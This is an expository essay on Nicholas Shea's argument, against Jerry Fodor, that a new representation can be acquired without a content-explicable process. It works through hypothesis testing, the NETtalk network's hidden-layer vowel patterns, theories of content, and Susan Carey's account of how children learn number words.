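# Nicholas Shea's argument that learning a new concept need not be explained by content

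## What is Fodor's argument that new concepts cannot be learned?

People seem to learn new concepts all their lives. An apprentice mechanic, for example, comes to think about carburettors for the first time. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) argued that this cannot be learning. He held that to learn is to test a hypothesis, and nobody can test a hypothesis about carburettors without already being able to think about them. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) and a long essay of 1981, he concluded that nearly all the concepts people express with single words are innate, a view philosophers call radical concept nativism. "Innate" here means that a person does not acquire the concept by learning or by any other psychological process.

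Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of mind and cognitive science, thinks Fodor took too narrow a view of what a psychological explanation can be. He argues this in a short commentary on the psychologist Susan Carey's work in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (2011), and in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* (2016), a chapter on neural networks in a volume edited by Vincent Müller.

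### Some terms

Suppose someone smells something sour in the fridge and thinks that the milk has gone off. Her thought is a representation, an internal state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. Its content is what it stands for, in this case that the milk has gone off. One part of the thought, MILK, can also be part of other thoughts, such as the thought that the milk is on the top shelf. A representation that is a part of complete thoughts in this way is a concept. Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals.

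One state carries correlational information about another when its occurrence changes the other's probability. A sour smell carries such information about spoiled milk because it makes spoiled milk more probable. If the smell comes from an old yoghurt instead, a person who concludes that the milk is spoiled is mistaken, but the smell itself is not an error. Philosophers disagree about what else a representation requires, though all sides accept, as Shea notes, that correlational information alone is not enough. Fodor wrote about concepts, and Shea extends the discussion to representations without parts, such as an alarm state with the content that there is a snake on the ground, in which nothing stands separately for the snake or the ground.

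Shea's main examples are neural networks, computer models made of many simple units. Each unit holds a number, its activation. Modellers code an example into the input units and read the network's answer off the output units. The units in between are called the hidden layer. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activation raises or lowers the next one's. Before training, the weights are usually random, so the answers are no better than chance. In a common form of training, a learning algorithm compares each answer with the right one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over many examples. Nobody specifies in advance what the hidden units should respond to.

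### The argument

Reconstructions of Fodor's early argument differ in detail. In outline it runs:

1. Learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis about which things fall under it.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts that she already has.
3. Most concepts that people express with single words are not built out of simpler concepts.
4. So, for most of these concepts, a learner would need the concept in order to state the hypothesis, and therefore nobody learns them.

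On the assumption that a concept is either learned or innate, they are innate.

The second premise is easiest to see in experiments that psychologists have called concept learning. Laurence and Margolis (2002) retell Fodor's version in *Radical Concept Nativism*. The experimenter invents a word, "flurg", and shows the subject a series of cards. She says whether each card is flurg and hears whether she was right. If a card with a green circle is flurg, she might guess that flurg things are circles, until a red circle turns out not to be flurg. Eventually she settles on the hypothesis that flurg things are the green ones, and she sorts the cards reliably from then on. But she needed the concept GREEN to frame that hypothesis, and needed it again to notice that the cards were green. She has learned only which of her own concepts the experimenter had in mind.

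Fodor did not regard this part of the argument as new. In a 2005 talk, included in Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, he remarked that empiricists since Locke had assumed that people learn complex concepts but not simple ones. The disagreement was over how many concepts are simple.

Someone who had the concepts UNMARRIED and MAN, for instance, could combine them, confirm that bachelors are unmarried men, and so learn the concept BACHELOR. According to Cain, in *50,000 Innate Concepts*, Fodor entertained this account of how concepts could be learned in 1975 but by 1981 thought it hopeless, because so few words have definitions. One of his main examples was the verb "paint". Painting a thing is not just covering it with paint, because an exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint but does not paint them. It is not enough to add that an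 agent must do the covering, because someone who kicks a bucket of paint over his new shoes does not paint them. Nor is it enough that he does it on purpose. Michelangelo covered the Sistine ceiling with paint on purpose, but Fodor insisted that he was painting a picture on the ceiling and not painting the ceiling. If the definition instead required that covering the surface be the painter's main aim, Michelangelo would count as painting his brush every time he dipped it, which seems wrong. Laurence and Margolis suspect that this last verdict may reflect what it is odd to say and not what the word means, which is a fair worry about the whole method. Fodor also rejected the idea that concepts are prototypes, bundles of typical features, because prototypes do not combine as concepts do. The typical pet is a dog or a cat and the typical fish is something like a trout, but combining these prototypes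 does not produce the typical pet fish, a goldfish.

The standard example is the concept CARBURETTOR. An apprentice might try the hypothesis that a carburettor is a device that mixes fuel with air for an engine. But a fuel-injection system does the same job, and a wrecked carburettor mixes nothing and is still a carburettor. If no repair to the definition works, the only hypothesis that picks out the right things is that carburettors are the things that are carburettors, and she cannot consider that hypothesis unless she already has the concept. So her weeks in the garage "triggered" the concept, in Fodor's term, making available something she already had rather than teaching her something new. Weiskopf stresses in *The origins of concepts* that the trigger need not be evidence for anything and that its relation to the concept can be arbitrary.

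The resulting inventory of innate concepts is very large. Laurence and Margolis begin with the roughly 60,000 words that an ordinary adult knows. *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) includes nearly all of the 1.4 million entries in the English Wiktionary, and concepts for future inventions would add to that total. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have foreseen carburettors. He may well be right that the conclusion is false, but, as Laurence and Margolis reply, that does not show which premise to reject.

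### Why learning had to be rational

The first premise looks like the weak one. Carey, in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, points out that people memorise phone numbers and that animals come to avoid a new food after one bout of nausea, and neither involves choosing among hypotheses. Laurence and Margolis had already complained that such examples leave it unclear how anyone would get a *concept* that way. Shea agrees that hypothesis testing is too narrow a model of learning, and asks why Fodor found it so compelling.

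Shea's answer is that Fodor thought learning must be a rational step from some representations to others, and hypothesis testing is the obvious candidate for such a step. The idea stems from Fodor's general view of the mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he wanted a position between dualism, which posits a non-physical mind, and behaviourism, which tries to do without inner mental states. On his view, psychologists explain what people do by what their inner states are about. For example, a man takes an umbrella because he believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry. One physical state causes the next, and the sequence makes sense because of the states' contents.

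Shea calls a change explicable-by-content when it makes sense as a rational step, given what the states before and after it represent. He attributes to Fodor the assumption that any psychological process that produces a new representation must be explicable-by-content. On this assumption, psychology cannot explain how the apprentice acquires CARBURETTOR, because the concept does not follow from anything she could think before, and so acquiring it is not a rational step. It would be like getting a concept from a bump on the head or from neurosurgery. According to Shea, Fodor's objection to neural networks rests on the same assumption.

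Shea's diagnosis concerns something that he says Fodor left implicit, but Fodor's later writing supports the diagnosis well. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) quote a 2008 passage in which Fodor says that the experience from which one learns a concept must supply evidence about what the concept applies to. Fodor contrasts this with getting a concept by swallowing a pill. He adds that if concept learning is a cognitive process at all, hypothesis testing is the only candidate.

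### Building a concept without defining it

By the time Shea wrote, critics had a standard reply to Fodor's argument. John Macnamara gave an early form of it in 1986, and Eric Margolis, Robert Rupert and Stephen Laurence later developed it further. The reply starts from the question of what makes a mental symbol mean what it does, which Fodor's early argument does not address.

Laurence and Margolis borrow their answer from Fodor's later theory of content, called asymmetric dependence. On this theory, a symbol means *dog* because there is a lawful connection between dogs and its occurrence. A large cat on a dark night can also trigger the symbol, but this counts as an error because cats would not trigger it unless dogs did, whereas dogs would trigger it even if cats did not. The theory requires only a sustaining mechanism, which is whatever keeps the symbol causally connected to dogs in the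 right way. It does not require a definition or any particular belief about dogs, so two people who believe very different things about dogs can both have the concept DOG.

Margolis applied this in 1998 to concepts of natural kinds, such as animals, and he and Laurence later added evidence from experiments on children. When a child first meets a dog, she opens a new symbol for it, like an empty file, and begins to store how the dog looks, moves and sounds. Shape matters most. When Barbara Landau and her colleagues gave three-year-olds an invented name for an object, the children accepted the name for new objects of the same shape 95 per cent of the time, but for differently shaped ones only 60 per cent of the time.

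A child who relied on appearances alone would count toy dogs as dogs. But children also seem to assume that the members of a natural kind share something hidden that makes them what they are. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine a dog without its insides, and then a dog without its fur. For things like dogs, the children were more likely to say that losing the insides, rather than the outside, changed what the thing was or what it could do. So a child who finds out that the dog in the shop window is stuffed with foam will stop calling it a dog. Her memory of how dogs look and her assumption about hidden natures together keep her symbol connected to dogs.

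The child's old representations help cause her new concept DOG, but they do not define it and are not parts of it. She could give up many of her beliefs about how dogs look and sound and still think about dogs, as long as the concept's connection to dogs held. DOG can therefore be both simple and learned, a combination that Fodor's argument rules out.

Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, doubts that children really do this. The animal in front of the child is a domestic dog, but it is also a canine, like wolves and foxes. If she decides to apply her symbol to whatever shares the animal's hidden nature, she has not settled which nature she means, and it is hard to see what in her experience would settle it. Cain nonetheless grants that Laurence and Margolis have shown how someone *could* learn a simple concept, which is enough to answer an argument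 that such learning is impossible.

Shea accepts the reply but thinks it does not go far enough. The child in the story already represents shapes and sounds, and already supposes that kinds have hidden natures. Shea describes the step in which these come to support the new symbol as merely causal, so the reply goes part of the way towards his own view. Yet it still relies on existing representations, and a defender of Fodor could still insist that psychologists must explain the new concept through their contents. Shea asks whether a learner could build a new representation out of states that represent nothing and only carry correlational information.

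### Fodor's later positions

In 1998 Fodor allowed that concepts themselves might not be innate. In Shea's summary of this view, people instead have a separate innate disposition to acquire each concept. Fodor then had to explain why people typically acquire the concept DOORKNOB from encountering doorknobs rather than giraffes. Hypothesis testing would explain this, since doorknobs are good evidence about doorknobs. But if experience merely triggers a disposition, it is unclear why the trigger should be a doorknob.

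Fodor's solution was that to be a doorknob is to have the property that minds like ours latch on to after experience of typical doorknobs, much as being red is a matter of looking red to us. The link between the experience and the concept then follows from what a doorknob is. Shea answers that, even if this works for doorknobs, it will not work for the concept of a friend called John, because being John does not depend on how John strikes people. Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, argues that Fodor's list of the kinds of causal process is incomplete. She adds a third kind, "intelligible-causal processes", a proposal much in the spirit of Shea's.

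In the 2005 talk, Fodor strengthened his argument against learning but weakened his case for innateness. He dropped the premise that most concepts are simple. He now argued that people cannot acquire even BACHELOR by hypothesis testing, because anyone who can think about the property of being an unmarried man already has the concept. But he also argued that a concept nobody learns need not be innate, since people might acquire it by something like the imprinting that ethologists study in animals. He kept this position in his 2008 book, *LOT 2*.

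Margolis and Laurence reply with the example of a dancer who works out the steps of a Scottish country dance by watching her class. She corrects her description of the dance move by move. When she spots the one move she had left out, she has all the evidence she needs, and she puts the whole description together only after that. The process is not circular, because she does the testing before she has the concept.

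In the same book, Fodor sketched how people acquire new concepts without learning them. Experience gives a person a stereotype, such as a summary of what doorknobs are typically like, and from there "we jump, by some or other 'automatic' process" to the concept, under innate constraints. Shea observes that Fodor had by then accepted that people can acquire new concepts without testing hypotheses, but still did not conclude that a psychological process might not be explicable-by-content.

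Shea says he targets the early version of Fodor's argument, from 1975 and 1981, for simplicity. He thinks the later versions still treat far too much as innate. Margolis and Laurence, however, read Fodor's 2008 book as allowing that there may be no innate concepts. If they are right, showing that a concept is not innate would not count against Fodor's later view, and his remaining disagreement with Shea would be about whether the automatic jump is a matter for psychology or only for biology.

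## How does Shea think a neural network can gain a new representation?

Connectionists model the mind with neural networks. They hold that a network's representations are often distributed, which means that a pattern of activity over many units stands for something, as a pattern of lit bulbs on a scoreboard shows a number. Shea takes up one of Fodor's complaints about connectionism, that it offers nothing new. Fodor asked what these representations were distributed over and thought there were only two possible answers.

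If the units in a neural network are taken to be neurons, connectionism is only a claim about how brains store representations. Every psychological theory has to work in a brain somehow, and nobody thinks that each concept has its own neuron. Shea adds that modellers would be unlikely to take this view, because many of them do not equate their units with single neurons.

The other answer is that representations are distributed over other representations. Fodor and his colleagues read the philosopher Paul Churchland as holding this view, with each hidden unit standing for a small feature and a whole pattern standing for a weighted combination of those features. This would be the old project of building concepts out of simpler ones, which Fodor thought had already failed.

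Shea mentions some ways connectionists could try to defend that project, such as networks that recruit new hidden units as they learn. His own reply is that Fodor overlooked the possibility that the representations could be distributed over units that carry correlational information but do not themselves represent anything.

### Units that represent nothing

To show that a unit can fail to represent, Shea uses a network that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. For the inputs, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) report in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that they started with measurements of each sample at 61 wavelengths, every 5 nanometres from 400 to 700, and kept every fifth one, which left 12. Shea describes these as readings at 25-nanometre intervals between 400 and 700, which would make 13 if both ends counted, but the correct number is 12.

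In one version of the network, Laakso and Cottrell scaled each reading to a whole number from 0 to 255 and wrote it in binary as eight digits, each 0 or 1. Twelve readings of eight digits made 96 input units, one for each digit. The first reading of the first sample was 211, which is 11010011 in binary, or 128 + 64 + 16 + 2 + 1. The last 1 shows only that the number is odd, and it is hard to see what that would represent about a colour.

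The example is less convincing for the first digit, because a 1 there shows that the reading is at least 128. Someone could also say that the second digit represents 64, just as the 2 in 25 represents twenty. Shea would answer that a digit makes sense only as part of the whole numeral. But digits contribute to numerals in a regular way, much as concepts contribute to thoughts, so this answer need not persuade a defender of Fodor.

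Hidden units are a better example because nobody designs a code for them. In the binary inputs, greens were scattered among the other colours. After training, the patterns in the hidden layer fell into groups much like the ones people see. Laakso and Cottrell compared networks by measuring how far apart each network's patterns for different samples were. Networks with three to ten hidden units ended up with very similar arrangements (average correlation 0.93). Units in a three-unit network cannot match those in a ten-unit network one to one, so the similarity was in the arrangement of whole patterns.

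### NETtalk

Shea's main example is NETtalk, an early network that converted English spelling into speech sounds. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), by its makers Sejnowski and Rosenberg, contrasts it with a commercial system of the time that used pronunciation rules and a large table of irregular words. NETtalk had to learn both the regularities and the exceptions from examples.

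The network took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. The other six gave it some context, because the same letter can sound different in different words, as "a" does in "gave" and "have". Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, making 203. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the outputs stood mostly for features of speech sounds, such as where in the mouth a speaker makes the sound, and the other five stood for stress and syllable boundaries. Training could adjust 18,629 numbers, counting the weights and a threshold for each unit.

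A unit first adds up what it receives:

*E*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ

Here *s*ⱼ is the activation of unit *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*. The unit then turns this total into an activation between 0 and 1, close to 0 if the total is very negative and close to 1 if it is large and positive.

The weights began as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3. The learning algorithm, back-propagation, measured the error by squaring the differences between the 26 outputs and the correct ones, then worked backwards from the output layer to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It adjusted the weights after every word.

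One of the training texts was 1,024 words of a first-grader's recorded speech. After 50 passes through it, the network chose the right speech sound, or phoneme, 95 per cent of the time. It got 78 per cent right on the next 439 words from the same child without further training, so it had not just memorised the examples. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained networks on the 1,000 most common English words. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent on those words, but one with no hidden layer never got above 82 per cent.

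To find out what the hidden units were doing, they took a trained network with 80 hidden units and sorted its responses by letter and sound, so that "c" pronounced as in "cat" was one pairing and "c" pronounced as in "cent" was another. For each of the 79 pairings, they averaged each hidden unit's activation, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. They then grouped similar lists together. The main division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. They repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the same main groups appeared.

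These were averages, which could hide some overlap between individual patterns. But a well-trained network rarely gave a vowel sound for a consonant or the reverse, so the overlap was probably small. The code for the letters did not contain this grouping. Each letter had its own input unit, so the code for "a" was as different from the code for "e" as from the code for "t".

Shea treats patterns across the hidden layer as the smallest things in it that represent anything. Most hidden units took part in several regularities at once, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg found one that responded only to vowels, and perhaps it represented vowels by itself. Even if it did, it also began with random weights, so it does not count against Shea's view that the representation was new.

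### Did the patterns come to represent vowels?

A group of similar patterns is not yet a representation. Since philosophers disagree about what else is needed, Shea tries two theories of content.

Shea begins with Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence, on which a symbol's mistaken uses depend on its connection to what it means, and not the other way round. Before training, activity in NETtalk's hidden layer correlated with many features of the text, but there was no reason to think that some of these correlations depended on others. After training, one group of patterns correlated with vowels. It also correlated with the letters that usually spell vowels, which Shea describes as a disjunctive property of shape because a letter can have it by having any one of several shapes. He argues that the second correlation depends on the first, because the network would not have come to respond to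 those shapes if telling vowels from consonants had not helped it produce the right sound. On Fodor's theory, the patterns therefore represent vowels.

The other theory is Shea's own infotel semantics. It is a version of teleosemantics, the view that what a state represents depends on the function that evolution or learning has given it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with imaginary rabbits whose neurons fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. These rabbits survive more often, so responding to dogs becomes the neurons' function. In infotel semantics, content also depends on the information a state carries. A state may correlate with many things, and its content is the one whose correlation with it explains why evolution or training made the system behave as it does.

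On this theory, NETtalk's outputs represent phonemes because the modellers used phonemes as the standard for correcting it. The hidden layer at first carries only correlational information. After training, its patterns form two groups, one correlated with vowels and the other with consonants, and the output layer uses the difference to find the right sound. That is enough for the groups to represent vowels and consonants. So on both theories the hidden layer gains a representation it did not have before, which is the result Shea wants.

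### Two ways to divide up a network

If this is right, NETtalk gained a new representation by a process that is not explicable-by-content. It is therefore a counterexample to the assumption of explanation-by-content, which Shea attributes to Fodor.

Shea thinks this assumption lies behind Fodor's question about what representations are distributed over. He separates two reasons for dividing a network into parts. One is to explain how trained NETtalk pronounces a word, which requires picking out the parts that have content, called vehicles of content. In the hidden layer, these are the patterns for vowels and consonants. The other is to explain how those patterns formed, which requires picking out what Shea calls developmental units. These are the individual units, because back-propagation changes the weights between one unit and another using each unit's activation and its share of the error,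 a process that can be described without mentioning vowels.

Fodor treats the vehicles and the developmental units as the same things. This makes sense if a new representation must arise by a rational step, since a rational step can start only from something with content. Without that requirement, the vehicles can be distributed over developmental units that have no content. According to Shea, these units belong to a psychological explanation, in which the network learns from statistical patterns in its experience, so the account is not just a claim about neurons.

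### Did the letters and corrections already supply the content?

NETtalk had some representations from the start. Its input units stood for letters, and its designers had decided which sounds its outputs would stand for. Sejnowski and Rosenberg describe these codes as "innate" knowledge, though they say the network had no built-in knowledge specific to English. A defender of Fodor could say that the contents of these codes explain how the network came to represent vowels.

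Shea replies that the inputs played only a causal role. They helped to connect the hidden patterns to vowels, but the network contained no definition of a vowel as a complicated property of letter strings. If a vowel pattern meant "one of the strings on this list", where the list contained every string that produces the pattern, it could never be wrong, because any string that produced it would be on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the disjunction problem. A theory of content has to allow for the network to misclassify a consonant as a vowel.

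Shea has to claim that the network's learning in this case has no explanation in terms of content. It isn't enough that back-propagation handles only numbers and would produce the same weights whatever the numbers stood for, because on Fodor's view every mental process runs on physical causes and contents can still explain it. Shea's claim seems right for the inputs, because no information about which letters are in a string is a reason to start representing vowels.

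The error signal is harder to dismiss. If the network gives the "c" in "cent" a hard sound, the correction makes a soft sound more likely next time. At the output layer, this looks like a sensible response to being told the right answer, and the content of the correction explains it well. The corrections also contained the distinction between vowels and consonants. In the list of correct outputs in the appendix to Sejnowski and Rosenberg's paper, almost every vowel turns on at least one of three units for vowel height (high, medium or low), and almost no consonant does. Stress marks likewise go with vowels, while other letters get arrows pointing towards the stressed syllable. The network could hardly have learned these outputs without separating vowels from consonants somewhere. A defender of Fodor could add that the output code already defined a vowel as a sound with a height.

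Part of Shea's reply still applies. A hidden unit receives only a number, which back-propagation gets by multiplying the errors at the output units by the connecting weights and adding up the results. That number doesn't tell the unit that a letter is a vowel, and the height units are not parts of the hidden pattern. Nor did the network infer a thought about vowels from corrections such as "that should have been a soft c". But the contents of the corrections do help to explain why the hidden layer separated vowels from consonants rather than dividing the letters some other way, since the designers had chosen a code that described vowels and consonants differently, so "merely causal" is too weak a description of the error signal's role.

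Shea also mentions networks that learn without a teacher, which avoid the problem that NETtalk's teacher creates for his argument. A competitive network sorts its inputs into clusters without any right answers to compare them with. An auto-associative network, which learns to reproduce its own inputs, can pick out the typical member of a category even if it was never trained on that example. But when such a network has no further task, it is less obvious that its clusters represent anything, because it lacks the standard of correctness that NETtalk's teacher provides.

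### Does the dependence hold in the present?

Applying Fodor's theory of content to NETtalk raises a separate problem. Shea says that the network would not have *come to* respond to certain letter shapes if it had not come to respond to vowels. This is a claim about the network's training history, but Fodor's theory requires one connection to depend on another at the present time.

Fodor required that breaking the basic connection would break the others at that same moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Pavlov's dogs to explain why. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean *food*, and Fodor's requirement is meant to exclude such cases. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins considers a girl who learns to catch mice by practising on shrews, and reports Fodor's reply that only her current dispositions matter, however she acquired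 them. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a dissertation on Fodor and Fred Dretske, likewise describes Fodor's relations as "synchronic" and contrasts them with Dretske's appeal to how a state acquired its function.

Suppose that training is over and the weights are fixed. A spelling reform could break the connection between vowels and the vowel patterns if writers began to use the old vowel letters for consonants. The network would still respond to those letters in the same way, so its response to the letters does not depend on its response to vowels. If anything, its response to vowels depends on its response to the letters, since vowels affect the network only through letters. Scrambling the weights would also break the connection, but it would destroy both responses. Neither change gives the result that Shea needs.

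Fodor's theory has the same problem with dogs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Dogs affect a person's thoughts through how they look and sound. If dogs changed their appearance, the old appearance could still trigger the symbol, which suggests that the symbol means the appearance rather than the animal. In *Covariance II*, Cummins objects more generally that the theory gives the right answers only if its defenders carefully choose which link to imagine breaking in each case. Shea acknowledges in a note that it is unclear how to assess these hypothetical cases, and that firm conclusions are therefore hard to reach.

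Shea's argument requires NETtalk's hidden patterns to represent vowels, but Fodor's theory does not clearly imply that they do. If the patterns represent only certain letters in certain contexts, a defender of Fodor can say that the network built this content out of its existing representations of letters. NETtalk would then be another case of constructing concepts from simpler ones.

Infotel semantics avoids this problem because it takes account of the network's history. Its weakness is that people set NETtalk's standard of correctness by deciding what the outputs would stand for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor made a related objection to Dretske's theory. Suppose a learner is trained to use a symbol for dogs, but a fox would also have triggered it during training. If the symbol means *dog* and not *dog or fox* only because the teacher intended that, the theory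 has explained one meaning by relying on another. NETtalk could still have gained a new representation. But a young child's brain has no designer to decide what its states stand for, so NETtalk alone does not show that a child could do the same.

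## Do children learn numbers and faces in this way?

Many two-year-olds can count a row of five toys correctly but cannot fetch five toys when asked. They learn the routine of counting long before they learn what most of the number words mean. In his 2011 commentary, Shea argues that children gain new concepts when they work out these meanings, and that they do it by steps that are not explicable-by-content. He takes his account of the steps from Susan Carey's *The Origin of Concepts* (2009).

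### Carey's account of number

In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey starts with what infants can do before they have any number words. They can keep track of up to three or four objects at once by opening a separate memory record, or object file, for each. When an experimenter puts crackers into two buckets, infants use these files to decide which bucket to crawl to. Each file stands for one object and none stands for a number, but infants can compare two collections by pairing off their files. Infants also have a rough sense of quantity that works for larger collections, but they can't use it to tell 10 things from 11. Neither ability lets an infant think about exactly seven things.

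Middle-class American children learn to recite the number words, and to count with them, shortly after their second birthday, but at first the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They then learn the meanings one word at a time. A young two-year-old works out that "one" applies to single things, and treats the other number words as meaning roughly "some". She works out "two" seven to nine months later, then "three", then "four". She does not grasp how counting works until around three and a half or four, and from then on she can use every word in her list. The change shows up in many tasks at once. Before it, a child who knows only "one" and "two" cannot fetch five toys, and does not know what happens to the number when someone adds a toy to a group of five.

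On Carey's account, the child learns "one" by storing a model of a single object in long-term memory and applying the word to any collection that matches it one to one. She learns "two", "three" and "four" in the same way, but she cannot learn larger numbers like this because she cannot keep more files open. These four words also begin the list she has memorised. She notices that each step to the next word corresponds to adding one object, and she extends the pattern to the rest of the list. Carey calls this kind of process Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The learner first masters a set of symbols that have little or no meaning for her, called placeholders, and then gives them meaning by matching their structure to something she already understands.

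### Why Shea denies that the steps are inferences

Shea argues that before a child knows the word "one", she has no representation of the number. The word is only a sound to her, and her object file represents a biscuit, for example, but not how many there are. Both still carry correlational information about single things. The people around her tend to say "one" when there is a single thing, and she tends to have exactly one file open when she attends to a single thing. The sound and the open file therefore tend to occur together, and she comes to associate them. In Shea's view, the associated pair is a new symbol that represents the number one.

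According to Shea, this could not be an inference, because the child had nothing about oneness to infer from. The sound represented nothing, and although the file represented something, its content played no part in the learning. It mattered only that one file was open when one thing was there. The explanation is still psychological, because it appeals to patterns in the child's experience.

Shea gives a similar analysis of how the child gets from "four" to "five". She has already linked "one" to one open file, "two" to two, "three" to three and "four" to four. In each of the three steps from "one" to "four", moving to the next word goes with adding one file. She generalises from these steps by associating counting on with adding one. "Five" then becomes connected to collections of five, as the number after four, which she can still track with her files. Shea says that she acquires in this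 way the concept of a successor (the next number along) and a concept for each number word in her list.

It is less obvious that this step is not an inference, because generalising from three cases sounds like ordinary inductive reasoning. The answer depends on whether the child represents adding one or merely does it, and Shea thinks she merely does it. Her memory opens another file when another object appears, much as a cyclist leans into a bend without thinking about balance. If he is right, she does not have the premise "adding one gives the next word" until after she has made the connection.

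Carey's book suggests a way to treat the step as rational after all. Philosophers distinguish a symbol's wide content, which depends on its links to things in the world, from its narrow content, which depends on its role in inference. A child who has not yet connected "five" to collections of five still knows that it comes after "four" and before "six". Perhaps this knowledge gives the word a narrow content that she can reason from.

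Shea replies that a habit of saying one sound after another is not an inference. To treat the habit as an inference, we would already have to know what "four" and "six" mean. If their contents depended on their links to other words, the explanation would either go on forever (a regress) or make the content of every word depend on the whole network (holism). Shea avoids both by requiring that the inferences that fix a concept's narrow content hold between concepts that already have wide content. The child's words from "five" upwards have no wide content before the step, so on his view they have no narrow content that could explain the step.

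### Is the child being rational?

In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, her reply to commentators, Carey calls her answer to Shea tentative because she is not sure what philosophers mean by explanation by content. She accepts his description of a child who builds an uninterpreted model out of the counting words and then interprets it. But she says the model is uninterpreted only in the sense that it lacks wide content. She holds that it does have narrow content, and that building and using such a model is a rational process in which the child checks her guess against further experience. She also thinks the holism is harmless, because only some of a symbol's connections fix its content.

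This deals with the worry that every change of belief would change every concept, but it is less clear that it gives the counting words any content to begin with. The letters of the alphabet also come in a fixed order, and Carey herself compares the child's early list to them. The order does help explain what happens next, since the child matches it to the growing size of collections. Carey treats the order as a kind of content and Shea treats it as a fact about sounds, and the children's behaviour doesn't seem to show which of them is right.

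Carey also asks Shea whether acquiring a skill is explicable by content, since learning to count is learning a skill. If skills are not explicable by content, exceptions to the assumption of explanation-by-content are easy to find. If they are, counting is not an exception. Carey thinks they are, and she says much the same about "one". The child learns a procedure for matching collections to a stored model, and builds it from abilities that infants already have. So the child has the materials for a hypothesis about oneness, though only in the form of things the child can do. This account improves on Shea's, because a bare association leaves it unclear why "one" should come to mean a number and not simply an object. But Shea could accept that skills are an exception, since he claims only that there are exceptions, not that they are rare.

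By 2014 Carey had moved closer to Shea's view. She cited his commentary and wrote that some steps in bootstrapping are "subpersonal", meaning that mental processes carry them out without the person reasoning. Her example was the link between "three" in the counting list and "three" as a word for collections of three. The child probably makes this link by association because the two words sound the same.

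Carey also described an experiment with Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg had trained for over 30 years. Alex could already use "one" to "six" for collections of objects. Pepperberg taught him the names of the written numerals 7 and 8, and then that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 bigger than 7. Nobody had paired these names with seven or eight objects. Yet the first time someone showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he gave the right word. Shown eight, he said "seven" and immediately corrected himself. When asked which colour had seven or eight blocks, he was right 11 times out of 12. Carey says Alex received no feedback on these answers, so he was not confirming a hypothesis. She calls his leap sensible given his experience, but not logically justified. This weakens one of her earlier reasons for calling the child's step rational, since Alex made a similar leap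 without checking it.

### What counts as learning

In her 2011 response, Carey defines learning as a computational process that operates on representations, and uses "innate" to mean "not learned". On these definitions, some representations must be innate, because the first episode of learning needs representations to operate on. She adds that a change can depend on experience without being learned, as when children need food to grow taller.

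On this definition, a process that built a representation entirely out of states that represent nothing would not be learning, so the representation would be innate. Fodor would then be right by definition in the very cases that matter most to Shea. The definition doesn't make the child's "one" innate, because an object file is a representation even if its content doesn't help explain the learning. But it would make a network's representations innate if the network started with none. Shea doesn't count those as innate, because he thinks a representation is innate only if no psychological process produced it.

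Carey's wider 2014 definition requires only that representations change in response to inputs that a scientist can see as evidence relevant to the change. One of her examples is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. Nestlings watch the night sky turn and store the pattern of stars around its centre of rotation. When researchers made a planetarium sky turn around an arbitrary point, the birds later treated that point as north. Carey says the birds do not choose among hypotheses or build the new representation from simpler ones. Shea's cases easily fit this definition.

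### Combining concepts the child already has

Shea's reading of the number case depends on Carey being roughly right about how children learn numbers. Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist whose commentary appeared beside Shea's, doubts Carey's account. She thinks it neglects children's rough sense of quantity. A child could learn that "two" applies to a collection of about two things that is also a thing and another thing. The child would then see that adding things one at a time gives larger and larger quantities, without relying on the order of the counting list. On this account, concepts of number would come from combining existing concepts, as Fodor supposed, and the change would be explicable-by-content.

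Some of her evidence comes from children who know the number words up to "three". When researchers taught them "four", the children wrongly applied it to five things more often than to much larger collections, which suggests that they had linked it to a rough quantity. She also doubts that people can readily use the order of a list they have memorised. Most Americans know their national anthem, but they may have to run through it to tell whether "stripes" comes before "gleaming".

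Carey answers that the rough sense of quantity has no representation of exactly one, so it cannot supply the idea that each number is one more than the last. She also asks why people without a counting list, such as the Pirahã of the Amazon, have not formed exact number concepts if combining the two abilities is enough. But she concedes that, contrary to her earlier view, new evidence suggests children know that later number words mean larger numbers before they understand counting.

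A computer model by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues shows that the combining route can work in principle. As Carey describes it, the model learned "one" to "ten" by testing more than 11,000 hypotheses, and it went through stages much like children's. But its designers built in concepts of one, two, three and four things, along with powerful logical tools, and nobody knows whether three-year-olds have such tools.

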